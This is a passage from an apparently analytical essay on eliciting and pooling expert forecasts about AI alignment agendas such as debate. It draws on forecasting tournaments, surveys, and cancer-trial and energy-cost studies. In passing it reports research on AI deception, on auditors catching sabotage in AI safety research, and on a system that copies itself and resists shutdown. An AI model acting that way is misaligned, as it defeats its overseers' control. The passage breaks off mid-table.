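The questions also test bad behavior only indirectly, through the answers a model picks on a multiple-choice test. When Chen and colleagues used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on the multiple-choice questions. In conversations of up to 30 turns with an AI auditor, any improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

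### Twenty-five experts and 45 pairs of ideas

Wen and colleagues tested human experts on pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The experts weren't shown the results and had to predict which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues used 45 pairs of ideas from five areas of language-model research, including alignment. Five researchers judged the pairs in each area, so there were 25 researchers in total. About two thirds had published on their assigned topic, and the rest had read widely about it. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair, then chose one idea and gave a reason. Wen and colleagues discarded three of the 225 answers because the researcher had already read about both ideas.

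The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), slightly worse than chance. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. It was right on 29 of the 45 (64.4%).

With only 45 pairs, the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be from about 35% to 63%. If the experts and the model were equally good and made unrelated mistakes, a gap of seven pairs or more would appear about one time in seven. The pairs may also have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them a challenging subset, and their model got 77% right on the full set of 1,585. So the study is good evidence that these experts weren't much better than chance on these questions in nine minutes, but weaker evidence that the model was better than them.

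The scoring rules were stricter for the model. It saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and had to choose the same winner both times to get any credit. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25%, so Wen and colleagues somewhat underrate the ordinary frontier models of the time when they say that those models, with scores of around 50%, did no better than random guessing.

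The experts often favored the more mathematically complex idea when the simpler one had worked better. This matters when recruiting a panel on debate, because a theorem can make a method look more likely to work in practice than it is.

On average, an expert's answer matched the majority 75% of the time, about as often as reviewers match the final decision at a big AI conference. This indicates only a little shared judgment, because each expert's own vote is part of the majority, and five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

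### Why the best experts' 60% is too high

Wen and colleagues also report that the human experts' accuracy rises to 60% if you keep only the best performer in each area. They present this as a ceiling, but a reader could easily take it as evidence that some experts have real skill and an organiser only needs to find them.

Wen and colleagues picked the best experts using the same pairs on which they then scored them, which inflates their scores. If five people answered nine questions (the average number in each area) by tossing coins, each would get 4.5 right on average, but the luckiest of the five would get about 6.2 right, or 69%. So a score of 60% for the best of five is no evidence of skill. It's lower than independent guessing would usually produce, perhaps because the experts shared some wrong beliefs, which made it less likely that one of them would get lucky.

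To learn whether the best experts were really better, the organiser would have to choose them using some pairs and test them on others, as Colson and Cooke did with expert panels.

The same luck would affect the weights on a debate panel. If twelve people guessed on 15 questions like these, the top scorer would get about 71% right on average, and a rule that favoured that person would give most of the influence to somebody chosen at random.

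Seeds that nobody can answer well can still be useful, because they show who knows their limits. If two experts are both right 49% of the time, one who says 50% for every pair gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one who is always 80% sure of their choice gets a worse 0.35. The classical model would usually favour the less confident expert too, if the seeds asked for ranges. Wen and colleagues asked only for a choice, so their study can't show whether the experts realised how little they could predict.

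That kind of weighting makes the pooled estimate less overconfident but no better informed. On a question about debate, it might give most of the weight to people who answer 50% because they have no idea. A funder would at least learn that the confident answers came from people with a record of overconfidence.

### Are the results predictable at all?

A follow-up from May 2026 suggests that such results can be predicted, so unpredictability may not be why the experts failed. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, with one benchmark deciding each pair. A small model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% right after fine-tuning, against 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. They also required the answer to be the same whichever idea came first.

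Mule and colleagues' best model scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test questions without any further training. That is below the 77% that the earlier system reached on what seems to be much the same set, but it shows that descriptions of ideas contain clues about which will win. It is unclear how many of those clues a human could use. A fine-tuned model has seen the outcomes of thousands of comparisons, while a researcher may remember a few dozen, and Mule and colleagues didn't test any human experts.

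Some pairs are also much easier than others. The fine-tuned model got 71% right when two ideas had fairly similar scores and about 85% when the scores were further apart. An organiser who wants to separate skilled experts from the rest should avoid near-ties, because their results may depend on luck in a training run.

The answer key needs checking too. Wen and colleagues used a language model to extract results from papers, and their reviewers found errors in 11% of the labels in the first round of checks. One common mistake was to treat a measure as "higher is better" when lower was better. By the fourth round, the error rate had fallen to 2.5%. With 15 seeds, an 11% error rate would mean one or two wrong answers, which could take away much of a good expert's weight.

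### What happened to 28 safety researchers' ideas

The questions so far were about other people's experiments. Researchers might be better at judging their own ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), which Anthropic published in August 2026, provides a partial test. In that study, Claude autonomously trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, and 28 human researchers contributed ideas for comparison.

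The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to write a training method. Together they submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. Chen, Wen and Kirchner implemented each idea faithfully, used it to train a small model three times, and scored the results.

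On four of the seven failures, at least one human idea improved the model without damaging its general abilities. On the other three, no idea that preserved those abilities scored above zero.

A score of zero could hide a lot of progress, however. For each failure there were three to five benchmarks, and the score for each one was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 60%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score

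(0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.31.

If a method closed 60% and 50% on two of them and made no difference on the third, it would score zero. A method could also fail by making the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Claude's agents could revise their ideas after seeing a result, but the researchers couldn't, which is a serious handicap in this kind of work. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure and on average overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they note that the best of 150 noisy scores will be somewhat too high.

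The more important gap for an elicitation is that nobody asked the researchers how likely their ideas were to work. If someone submits a method with a 30% chance of success because it's the best they can think of in eight hours, its failure doesn't mean they made a bad forecast. Next time, an organiser could ask each researcher to predict the score of their own idea and of several others. Comparing the two kinds of prediction would also show whether researchers are too optimistic about their own work.

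On deception, the best human idea and Claude's best method were both based on training the model to give its honest answer even when somebody pressures it to lie. They differed mainly in refinements, but Claude's method scored higher, closing 82% of the gap. If refinements matter this much, experts who read a one-page summary of an agenda may lack the details that determine whether it works.

Claude's agents wrote 1,601 short papers that could also supply seed questions. They had to write one for each method before training, giving its reasoning and data but no results, and they couldn't change it afterwards. Each method also has a score. If Anthropic shared the papers and scores, an organiser could show experts a few papers and ask what score each method got. But the methods are often alike. For excessive agreement with users, 98% of them used the same basic technique, so the questions would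 mostly test judgment about fine details.

Human researchers find it difficult to predict the results of safety experiments, even when the question is new. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that researchers' predictions before six new experiments were on average 39.8% fully correct, 27.6% partly correct and 32.6% incorrect.

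Researchers who predict results poorly can still be good at research, because they can run an experiment, look at the result and try again. The same seems to be true of AI models. In the test by Jaffe and Sherburn, models and human experts proposed experiments one after another, and a separate AI agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same result. Other frontier models were close to chance on AlignmentForecastBench, where they had to answer without any feedback. The tasks and models differ, so this is only suggestive. But a panel judging an agenda also has to answer without feedback, so an excellent research record may be weak evidence of how well somebody forecasts.

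### Six seeds, from near to far

Here are six invented seeds for the debate panel. The target question is whether debate will help human judges supervise one of the most capable models in 2031. The seeds are ordered from closest to the target to most distant, and all have numerical answers so that experts can give three quantiles.

| Subject | Question | Main difference from the target |
|---|---|---|
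| Debate with a larger model | Debate raised judges' accuracy by 8 percentage points with a small model. How many points will it add with a model five times as large? | The larger model already exists and is far weaker than the models of 2031 |
| A new debate experiment | How many more of 200 questions will judges get right after a debate than after questioning one model? | No increase in the model's ability |
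| Another way to supervise AI | What percentage of planted errors will judges find if a model criticises its own answers? | No opposing debater |
| A fix for a known failure | What share of the gap to a perfect score will a new method for reducing deception close? | Benchmarks settle the answer, without a human judge |
| Side effects of training data | How often will GPT-4.1 choose answers that weaken oversight after training on flattering business advice? | The question is about damage, not about whether a safety method works |
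| General AI research | By how many points will one new prompting method beat another on a mathematics benchmark? | Nothing to do with alignment |

Questions in the bottom rows are easy to find. Those in the top two might come up only a few times a year, so the organiser would probably have to pay for the experiments. The order of the middle rows is open to argument, but the top row is clearly better than the rest because it requires experts to predict what happens when a model becomes more capable, and the main uncertainty about debate is whether it still works on stronger systems.

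Even there, the jump is small. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried Claude's methods on models up to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the improvements held up. An expert would deserve some credit for predicting this, but all of these models were much weaker than today's best, and none could have outwitted the people testing it.

### From next month's experiment to a ten-year programme

Performance weighting for an alignment agenda assumes that people who are good at predicting next month's experiment are also good at judging a programme that may take ten years. Nobody has tested this assumption. Over ten years, researchers change direction, developers change how they build models, and funders lose interest. An expert can understand training runs very well without being able to predict any of these changes.

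A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this step. Let r be the correlation between experts' seed scores and their real skill at short-run prediction. It is below 1 because 15 questions are a noisy test. Let s be the correlation between short-run skill and skill at judging long programmes. If the noise in the test has nothing to do with long-run skill, then

correlation between seed scores and long-run skill = r × s.

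If r is 0.6 and s is 0.8, their product is 0.48, and seed scores account for about 23% of the differences in long-run skill. If s is only 0.3, the product is 0.18, and seed scores account for about 3%, so weights based on them would be close to random. Adding more seeds raises r but does not change s.

The value of s is probably higher for calibration than for insight. Someone who gives narrow ranges for next month's result and keeps missing will probably be too sure about 2035 as well. There is less reason to expect that someone who guesses well about the effect of flattering business advice will have much insight into the future of debate.

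The fine-tuned models in the follow-up study show that the model that does better on one set of questions can do worse on another. Mule and colleagues trained one version of their small model to give only an answer, and another to reason first. On their own questions, the answer-only version scored 77% and the reasoning version 71%. On the questions from Wen and colleagues, the answer-only version scored 63% and the reasoning version 67%. The reasoning version also did better on questions from outside language research, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, though both scored below 50%. Somebody who had weighted the two versions by their results on the first set would have relied more on the weaker one for the other two sets. These are two computer models and not twelve experts, but the questions changed only from one set of benchmark results to another, which is a much smaller change than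 moving from a benchmark to a ten-year programme.

An organiser can partly test the assumption by asking seed questions from two rows of the table, say 15 about new debate experiments and 15 about the side effects of training data. That makes 30 questions, the most that Hemming and colleagues advise for one IDEA panel. If the experts who do best on one set also do best on the other, skill carries over at least between those two topics. With twelve experts, the two rankings would need a correlation of about 0.6 to make luck an unlikely explanation. If the rankings are only weakly correlated, the organiser has no good reason to expect either to hold for the target, and should weight everyone equally.

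Records of how well people judged long research programmes in other fields might help to estimate s, but the panel itself would provide the most direct evidence. Some questions on the debate sheet resolve at the end of 2029 and others in 2031 and 2032. If the organisers keep every expert's answers from 2027, they can check whether the experts who did well on the seed questions also did well on these. A panel of twelve would be too small to give a precise answer, so several funders would have to keep such records and share them.

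## What should be done when experts disagree at the root?

Suppose ten experts on debate finish the second round of a panel. Five give debate a 60% chance of working on the most capable systems, and five give it 2%. They have read the same briefing, agreed on what the question means and heard one another's reasons. The organiser weights them equally and reports the mean, 31%, which none of the ten believes.

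Another rule averages the odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5 and 2% to odds of 0.0204. To get the geometric mean of odds, the analyst multiplies the ten odds together and takes the tenth root. With two equal camps, that is the same as

√(1.5 × 0.0204) = 0.175,

or a probability of 0.175/1.175 = 15%. Nobody believes 15% either. The median doesn't help, because any number between 2% and 60% has five experts on each side. Analysts would usually report the midpoint, which is 31% again, but an eleventh expert could move the median all the way to 2% or 60%.

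### Which average, and when

The mean suits a funder who thinks one camp understands debate correctly but can't tell which. If each camp has an even chance of being right, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense when the experts see the problem in roughly the same way and differ in how strongly they read the evidence. Its formal advantage is that the organiser gets the same answer by pooling before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose an experiment goes badly, and everybody agrees that this result was four times as likely if debate will eventually fail as if it will work. Each expert divides their odds by four, which takes the camps to 27% and 0.5%. The geometric mean of the new odds gives 4.2%, and so does updating the earlier pooled estimate of 15%. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the order matters, because averaging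 the updated estimates gives 13.9%, while updating the earlier average of 31% gives 10.1%.

This apparent flaw in the mean comes from leaving the camps' weights unchanged. The pessimists thought a bad result more likely than the optimists did, so after seeing one, the funder should raise the pessimists' weight from 50% to 64%. The mean is then 10.1% both ways.

A practical weakness of the geometric mean is that it depends heavily on very small probabilities. If the five pessimists had said 0.1% instead of 2%, the mean would have dropped by only one point, to 30%, but the geometric mean would have dropped from 15% to under 4%. Few people could explain why they believe 0.1% rather than 2%. The pooled estimate also becomes zero if one of them says zero.

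### Two models of the same problem

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, published in a climate research journal, Keith (1996) argued that combining judgments can be the wrong thing to do when the experts hold different models of the problem.

The ten experts might all think that judges in a debate catch a lie whenever the honest debater points to a flaw simple enough to check, and disagree only about how often such a flaw exists. Their estimates would then be a bit like ten measurements of one quantity, and averaging them should cancel some of the errors. But five experts might instead think exposing a lie is always easier than defending it, however clever the debaters are, while the other five think a debater far more capable than its judge can win with any answer. If their estimates averaged 31%, that average wouldn't describe a third theory on which debate works 31%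 of the time.

A funder could reply that the 31% expresses uncertainty about which theory is true and isn't itself a theory, and that anyone who has to spend money this year needs a number like that. This is fair, but the funder then has to explain where the weights on the theories came from. A head count isn't a good source, since half the experts can hold a view without its having a 50% chance of being right. The mean also depends on how many experts from each camp the organiser invited, as it does with insiders and outsiders.

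Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, likewise treats combining experts' judgments as sensible in some studies and not in others. For the debate panel, the facilitator can find out which case applies by asking the optimists and pessimists to explain how debate would succeed or fail. If they give the same explanation but different estimates, pooling those estimates is reasonable.

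### The tournament of 2022

The best-documented split of this kind is about the danger from AI, not about any plan for reducing it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate forecasts) and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. From June to October the participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive reasons and used reciprocal scoring on the long-run questions, which required participants to predict other forecasters' answers.

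The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The first two rows are from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the experts in the last two are AI specialists. For AI, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity would die within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people would be left.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
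| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

Neither group persuaded the other much. Forecasts also varied widely around the medians. According to a comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th.

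The format may be partly to blame. The teams had 59 questions to discuss, and one superforecaster wrote afterwards that he would have preferred to concentrate on the few that mattered most, such as how suddenly AI would pass human ability. He thought the discussion produced little after the first couple of weeks, though it lasted nearly three months.

### Which group has been right so far?

The participants stopped updating these forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and some of the short-run questions have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the first 38 of 172 questions.

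Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of progress, experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Experts had given that a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters also underestimated progress the most over the following 18 months, and AI experts less so.

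But the superforecasters did better on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. The actual figure was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple forecast that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend.

People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk, so performance weights based on the 38 questions would have had little effect on the dispute. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, and a longer test might reveal a difference in accuracy between the camps that this one couldn't.

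The pooled median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This is good evidence for pooling forecasts about benchmarks and hydrogen prices, where people's errors scatter around the truth, but weak evidence for pooling two theories of what a superintelligence would do.

The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI is still relevant to risk. They had said that if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, they would more than quadruple their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. Anyone who still accepts that reasoning and now expects artificial general intelligence sooner should be more worried than they were in 2022.

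### Eight weeks of argument

The institute followed the tournament with a project on AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

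At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this change came from the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

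The mean of the final medians is 10%, while their geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. So the choice of pooling rule alone changes the answer by a factor of about six.

The groups understood each other well enough to summarise the opposing arguments, but they had trouble finding evidence that would move both of them. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. Finding one would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would move them, and not finding one would reassure the concerned group. Even so, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

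Most of the other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways.

This is awkward for anyone who wants the two groups to judge an alignment agenda together. Sceptics who already put the risk at 0.12% can't be reassured much by good news about debate, and neither could the superforecasters who rated the Superalignment question. But the sceptics don't necessarily expect debate to fail, since someone who thinks AI will be easy to control might give debate better odds than its inventors do. No published study has asked both groups, and an organiser shouldn't assume that the people least worried about AI are the ones who give debate a 2% chance of working.

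Some of the gap came from the date in the question. Both groups were nearly 90% sure that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in almost all economically relevant kinds of thinking. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The rest of the gap seems to come from more basic habits of thought. The sceptics started by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. No seed question would settle which starting point is better.

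### The institute's panel in 2026

The institute now surveys a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, roughly every month. The panel includes computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters.

Experts and superforecasters now give similar answers on several questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, both groups' median forecast was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact on society since the summer of 2025, and the superforecasters had moved about twice as far. Nine months of rapid AI progress may have changed their minds more than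 months of paid persuasion did in 2022.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The experts' median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI advances slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it advances rapidly. Some of the apparent disagreement about danger is therefore probably disagreement about how fast AI will advance, and an organiser can check this by asking everyone to forecast under both scenarios.

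Without a scenario, the experts put the same catastrophe at 5%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had said 12%, but they were different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The AI safety leaders surveyed before their summit in February 2026 gave a median of 25%, although their question also counted a permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies. All three groups could reasonably be called experts, so the estimate attributed to "the experts" depends heavily on who is invited.

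Agreement on a number can also be misleading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers forecasts on AI companies from late 2025, in which experts and superforecasters mostly gave similar figures. Some forecasters explained the high valuations and data-centre construction as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to generate a lot of revenue. An organiser who collected only the numbers would have missed this disagreement.

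### Do the unconcerned know less?

One explanation for the split is that unconcerned experts have never studied the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 replies. The respondents formed two clusters, one that saw AI as a tool that developers can control and turn off, and one that expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

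Respondents also rated how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gathering resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but his results show that at least 37% knew a little about it.) The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas like this, and Field concludes that AI safety researchers should begin by explaining their concepts clearly.

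The opposite explanation fits the same data. People who already thought AI was dangerous may have gone into safety work and learned its vocabulary there. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and half of the worried ones and 2% of the others read up on AI safety. Even if the reading changes nobody's mind, knowledge and concern will be very strongly related. Of the 68 researchers who now know the terms, 74% will be worried, compared with 5% of the 932 who don't.

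Field's sample makes this hard to rule out. Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship Field belonged to. People who apply for a fellowship in AI safety have usually already decided that the subject matters. The survey's terms also come from one school of thought, so a roboticist may have considered whether a machine would resist being turned off without knowing the term safety researchers use for it.

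The adversarial collaboration is a better test of whether ignorance explains the split, because the sceptics in it spent a median of 80 hours on the subject. Their estimates moved by 0.02 percentage points, which is strong evidence that ignorance didn't cause the disagreement among those 22 people. It is weaker evidence about the machine-learning researchers in Field's survey, many of whom had never encountered the arguments.

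Selection also affected the other studies. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out before the end. Those who stayed for months in a tournament about human extinction were probably not typical of their professions.

The same thing will happen on a panel about debate, even if no one has a financial interest. Researchers choose to work on debate because they find it promising, so the people who know it best were optimistic before they knew much about it. To separate this selection effect from the effect of learning about debate, an organiser could recruit researchers who have no opinion on it, have a random half study it for a week, and compare the two halves' estimates. If estimates typically differ by 25 percentage points from person to person, it would take about 25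 people in each half to detect a 20-point effect reliably. That is too many for one panel, but a funder could run the experiment once with graduate students and use the result for years.

### Reporting a split

The simplest alternative to a single figure is to report the camps separately: five experts near 60%, five near 2%, and the belief that divides them. But an organiser who draws the line after seeing the answers can always find two groups, even if no camps exist. If ten estimates were spread evenly from 2% to 60%, for example, the upper half would average 47% and the lower half 15%. So the organiser should ask about the suspected dividing belief before anyone gives a probability, then group the experts by their answers. The question might be whether an honest debater keeps its advantage when both debaters are much cleverer than the judge.

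Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An organiser who publishes only the median leaves out that disagreement.

The organiser should also publish the experts' reasons, so that a funder can judge whether the pessimists know of a flaw in debate or just distrust long theoretical arguments in general. If they distrust such arguments in general, they would probably also give 2% for agent foundations, and the organiser can ask them to check this.

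The camps can also commit in advance to what would change their minds. Conditional trees, the interviews that McCaslin and colleagues tried, are one way to find suitable tests. Suppose the test pits an honest debater against one trained to win with false answers, in front of judges who know far less than either. The forecasts might look like this:

| | Chance of a pass | Debate works, after a pass | Debate works, after a failure |
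|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists (now 60%) | 75% | 70% | 30% |
| Pessimists (now 2%) | 20% | 6% | 1% |

A failure would cut the gap between the camps from 58 points to 29. A pass would widen it to 64, even though it would triple the pessimists' estimate. The test is still worth running, but mainly because a failure could change the optimists' minds about debate. If the organiser wants a result that could persuade the pessimists, they will have to specify a harder test.

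Finally, a funder can split the money between agendas. Say one camp gives debate a 60% chance of success and interpretability 2%, and the other camp gives the reverse. Both agendas average 31%, so a funder who backs only one has a 31% chance of success. If each agenda keeps three quarters of its chance of success on half the money, splitting gives one agenda 45% and the other 1.5% whichever camp is right, and a 46% chance that at least one works. If each keeps only half its chance, splitting gives about 31%, no better than backing one agenda.

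### When the split changes the decision

A funder is considering two agendas that cost $10 million each, and would value a success at $30 million. On agenda A, five experts say 60% and five say 2%. On agenda B, all ten say 31%, for similar reasons. The mean is the same, and so is the expected result of paying for either one:

0.31 × 30 − 10 = −0.7, a loss of $0.7 million.

Someone who sees only the means will turn down both.

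Suppose the funder could first pay $1 million for a pilot study of either agenda. A pilot for A would test the belief that divides the camps and would identify the right camp 80% of the time. The experts on B have no such division and agree that they could learn more only from the full project, so a pilot for B would waste $1 million.

For A, the funder begins with no idea which camp is right, so the pilot has an even chance of favouring the optimists. If it does, the chance of success rises to

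0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.484,

and paying for the full project brings an expected gain of 0.484 × 30 − 10 = $4.5 million. If the pilot favours the pessimists, the funder stops. The plan as a whole is worth

0.5 × 4.5 − 1 = $1.3 million.

So the funder should reject B and fund the pilot for A. The geometric mean would have obscured this even more, because 15% makes agenda A look hopeless.

The even chance in this calculation is the funder's own opinion, which the panel didn't measure, but it doesn't have to be exact. With these numbers, the pilot is the best choice if the funder gives the optimists between about a 35% and a 71% chance of being right. Below that range the funder should drop agenda A, and above it they should pay for the whole project straight away.

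## Where does pooled judgment stop being evidence?

The funder choosing between agendas A and B took the experts' 60% and 2% at face value. That makes sense only if similar experts have been roughly right about similar research. Nobody has such a track record for alignment agendas, so an organiser has to use track records from other fields and judge how well they fit.

### No base rate for research programmes

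Jacob Pfau, an alignment researcher, felt rather positive about eliciting latent knowledge, but when he tried to put a number on his optimism, he had no sense of how often research programmes succeed or how long they take. He describes this in a collection of short notes that opens with *When are model self-reports informative about sentience?*, and suggests looking at fields that mix mathematics with engineering, such as research on proteins and materials. Somebody could list past searches for, say, a material of a certain strength and lightness, with the year each search began and the year people gave up. He has also proposed tracing what became of old government research grants. He thought a single project funded by DARPA, the American defence research agency, might be comparable to working out the details of debate.

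Nobody seems to have compiled such a list for alignment, and it might help less than Pfau hoped. If a historian found 20 comparable programmes and 3 had succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. The historian would also have to decide which programmes were comparable and what counted as success, and defining success would raise all the same problems as it does for debate.

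Even a range that wide would be useful, because an expert who gave debate a 90% chance would have to explain why it was so much more promising than the other 20 agendas.

### Energy costs

Energy researchers have often asked experts to forecast the cost of wind turbines and other technologies, and some of the forecast dates have now passed. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' forecasts for six technologies with those from simple formulas, checking both against the costs observed in 2019. Some formulas used Wright's law, which assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage whenever total production doubles. Others used Moore's law, which assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage every year.

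The formulas' 90% ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Both the experts and the formulas overestimated costs for five of the six. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an announcement from the climate research institute CMCC, the researchers warn that this doesn't prove formulas are better in general. They had few technologies and at most ten years of data, and the technologies were related, so the five overestimates are not independent evidence.

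A large panel doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, as forecasts of wind power costs show. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) collected forecasts from 163 leading wind experts. Over the next five years, costs fell far more than the experts had predicted. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* estimates that onshore wind was getting cheaper with experience at two to four times its long-term rate. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, the forecasts of costs in 2050 were 50% lower than before.

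The energy study is only partly comparable to alignment. Wind experts understood turbines well, but Meng and colleagues think costs fell faster than expected largely because of policies and market forces. Similarly, debate researchers might be right about debate but wrong about whether developers will adopt it. However, the formulas forecast costs better than the experts did because they could extrapolate from years of cost data. Organisers have no comparable data for alignment agendas, so they can't use the study's main alternative to expert judgment.

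Experts may do better if they are asked about a project's traits instead. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation needed customising, then used the cost history of similar technologies to turn those ratings into forecasts. When they tried the method on solar and wind power, the projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. An organiser could also ask a debate panel about traits, such as how many steps of the plan researchers can test on today's models. But turning the ratings into a probability would require the list of past programmes that Pfau wanted.

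### Cancer trials

A clinical trial is closer to an alignment agenda, because it tests whether a promising idea works. In one study, 137 oncologists each forecast the results of five trials in their own specialty. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Pooling the forecasts improved the score to 0.25, but a simple rule based on past success rates scored 0.19. The pooled forecasts were also no better than chance at telling which trials would succeed.

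Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, got a more encouraging result. They collected 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials from 148 experts on breast and blood cancers. A random half of the experts first practised on five finished trials, with feedback. The practice made no significant difference, but both groups did better than they would have by always forecasting 50%, with Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.22 rather than 0.25. Given a successful and an unsuccessful trial, they would have rated the successful one higher 70% to 73% of the time.

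Beating 50% is easy when most trials fail. If three in ten succeeded, someone who always predicted 30% would score 0.21 without knowing anything about the treatments. The ranking result is better evidence of skill. It may not conflict with the earlier study, which seems to have had only about 15 trials, because luck can easily shift the ranking figure by 15 points in a sample that small.

The people who run clinical trials are the counterpart of the researchers who propose an alignment agenda. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the leaders of 4,443 newly registered trials and got forecasts from 740. The table compares their average forecasts with what happened in the trials whose outcomes were known.

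| Outcome | Trials | Average forecast | Actual share | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
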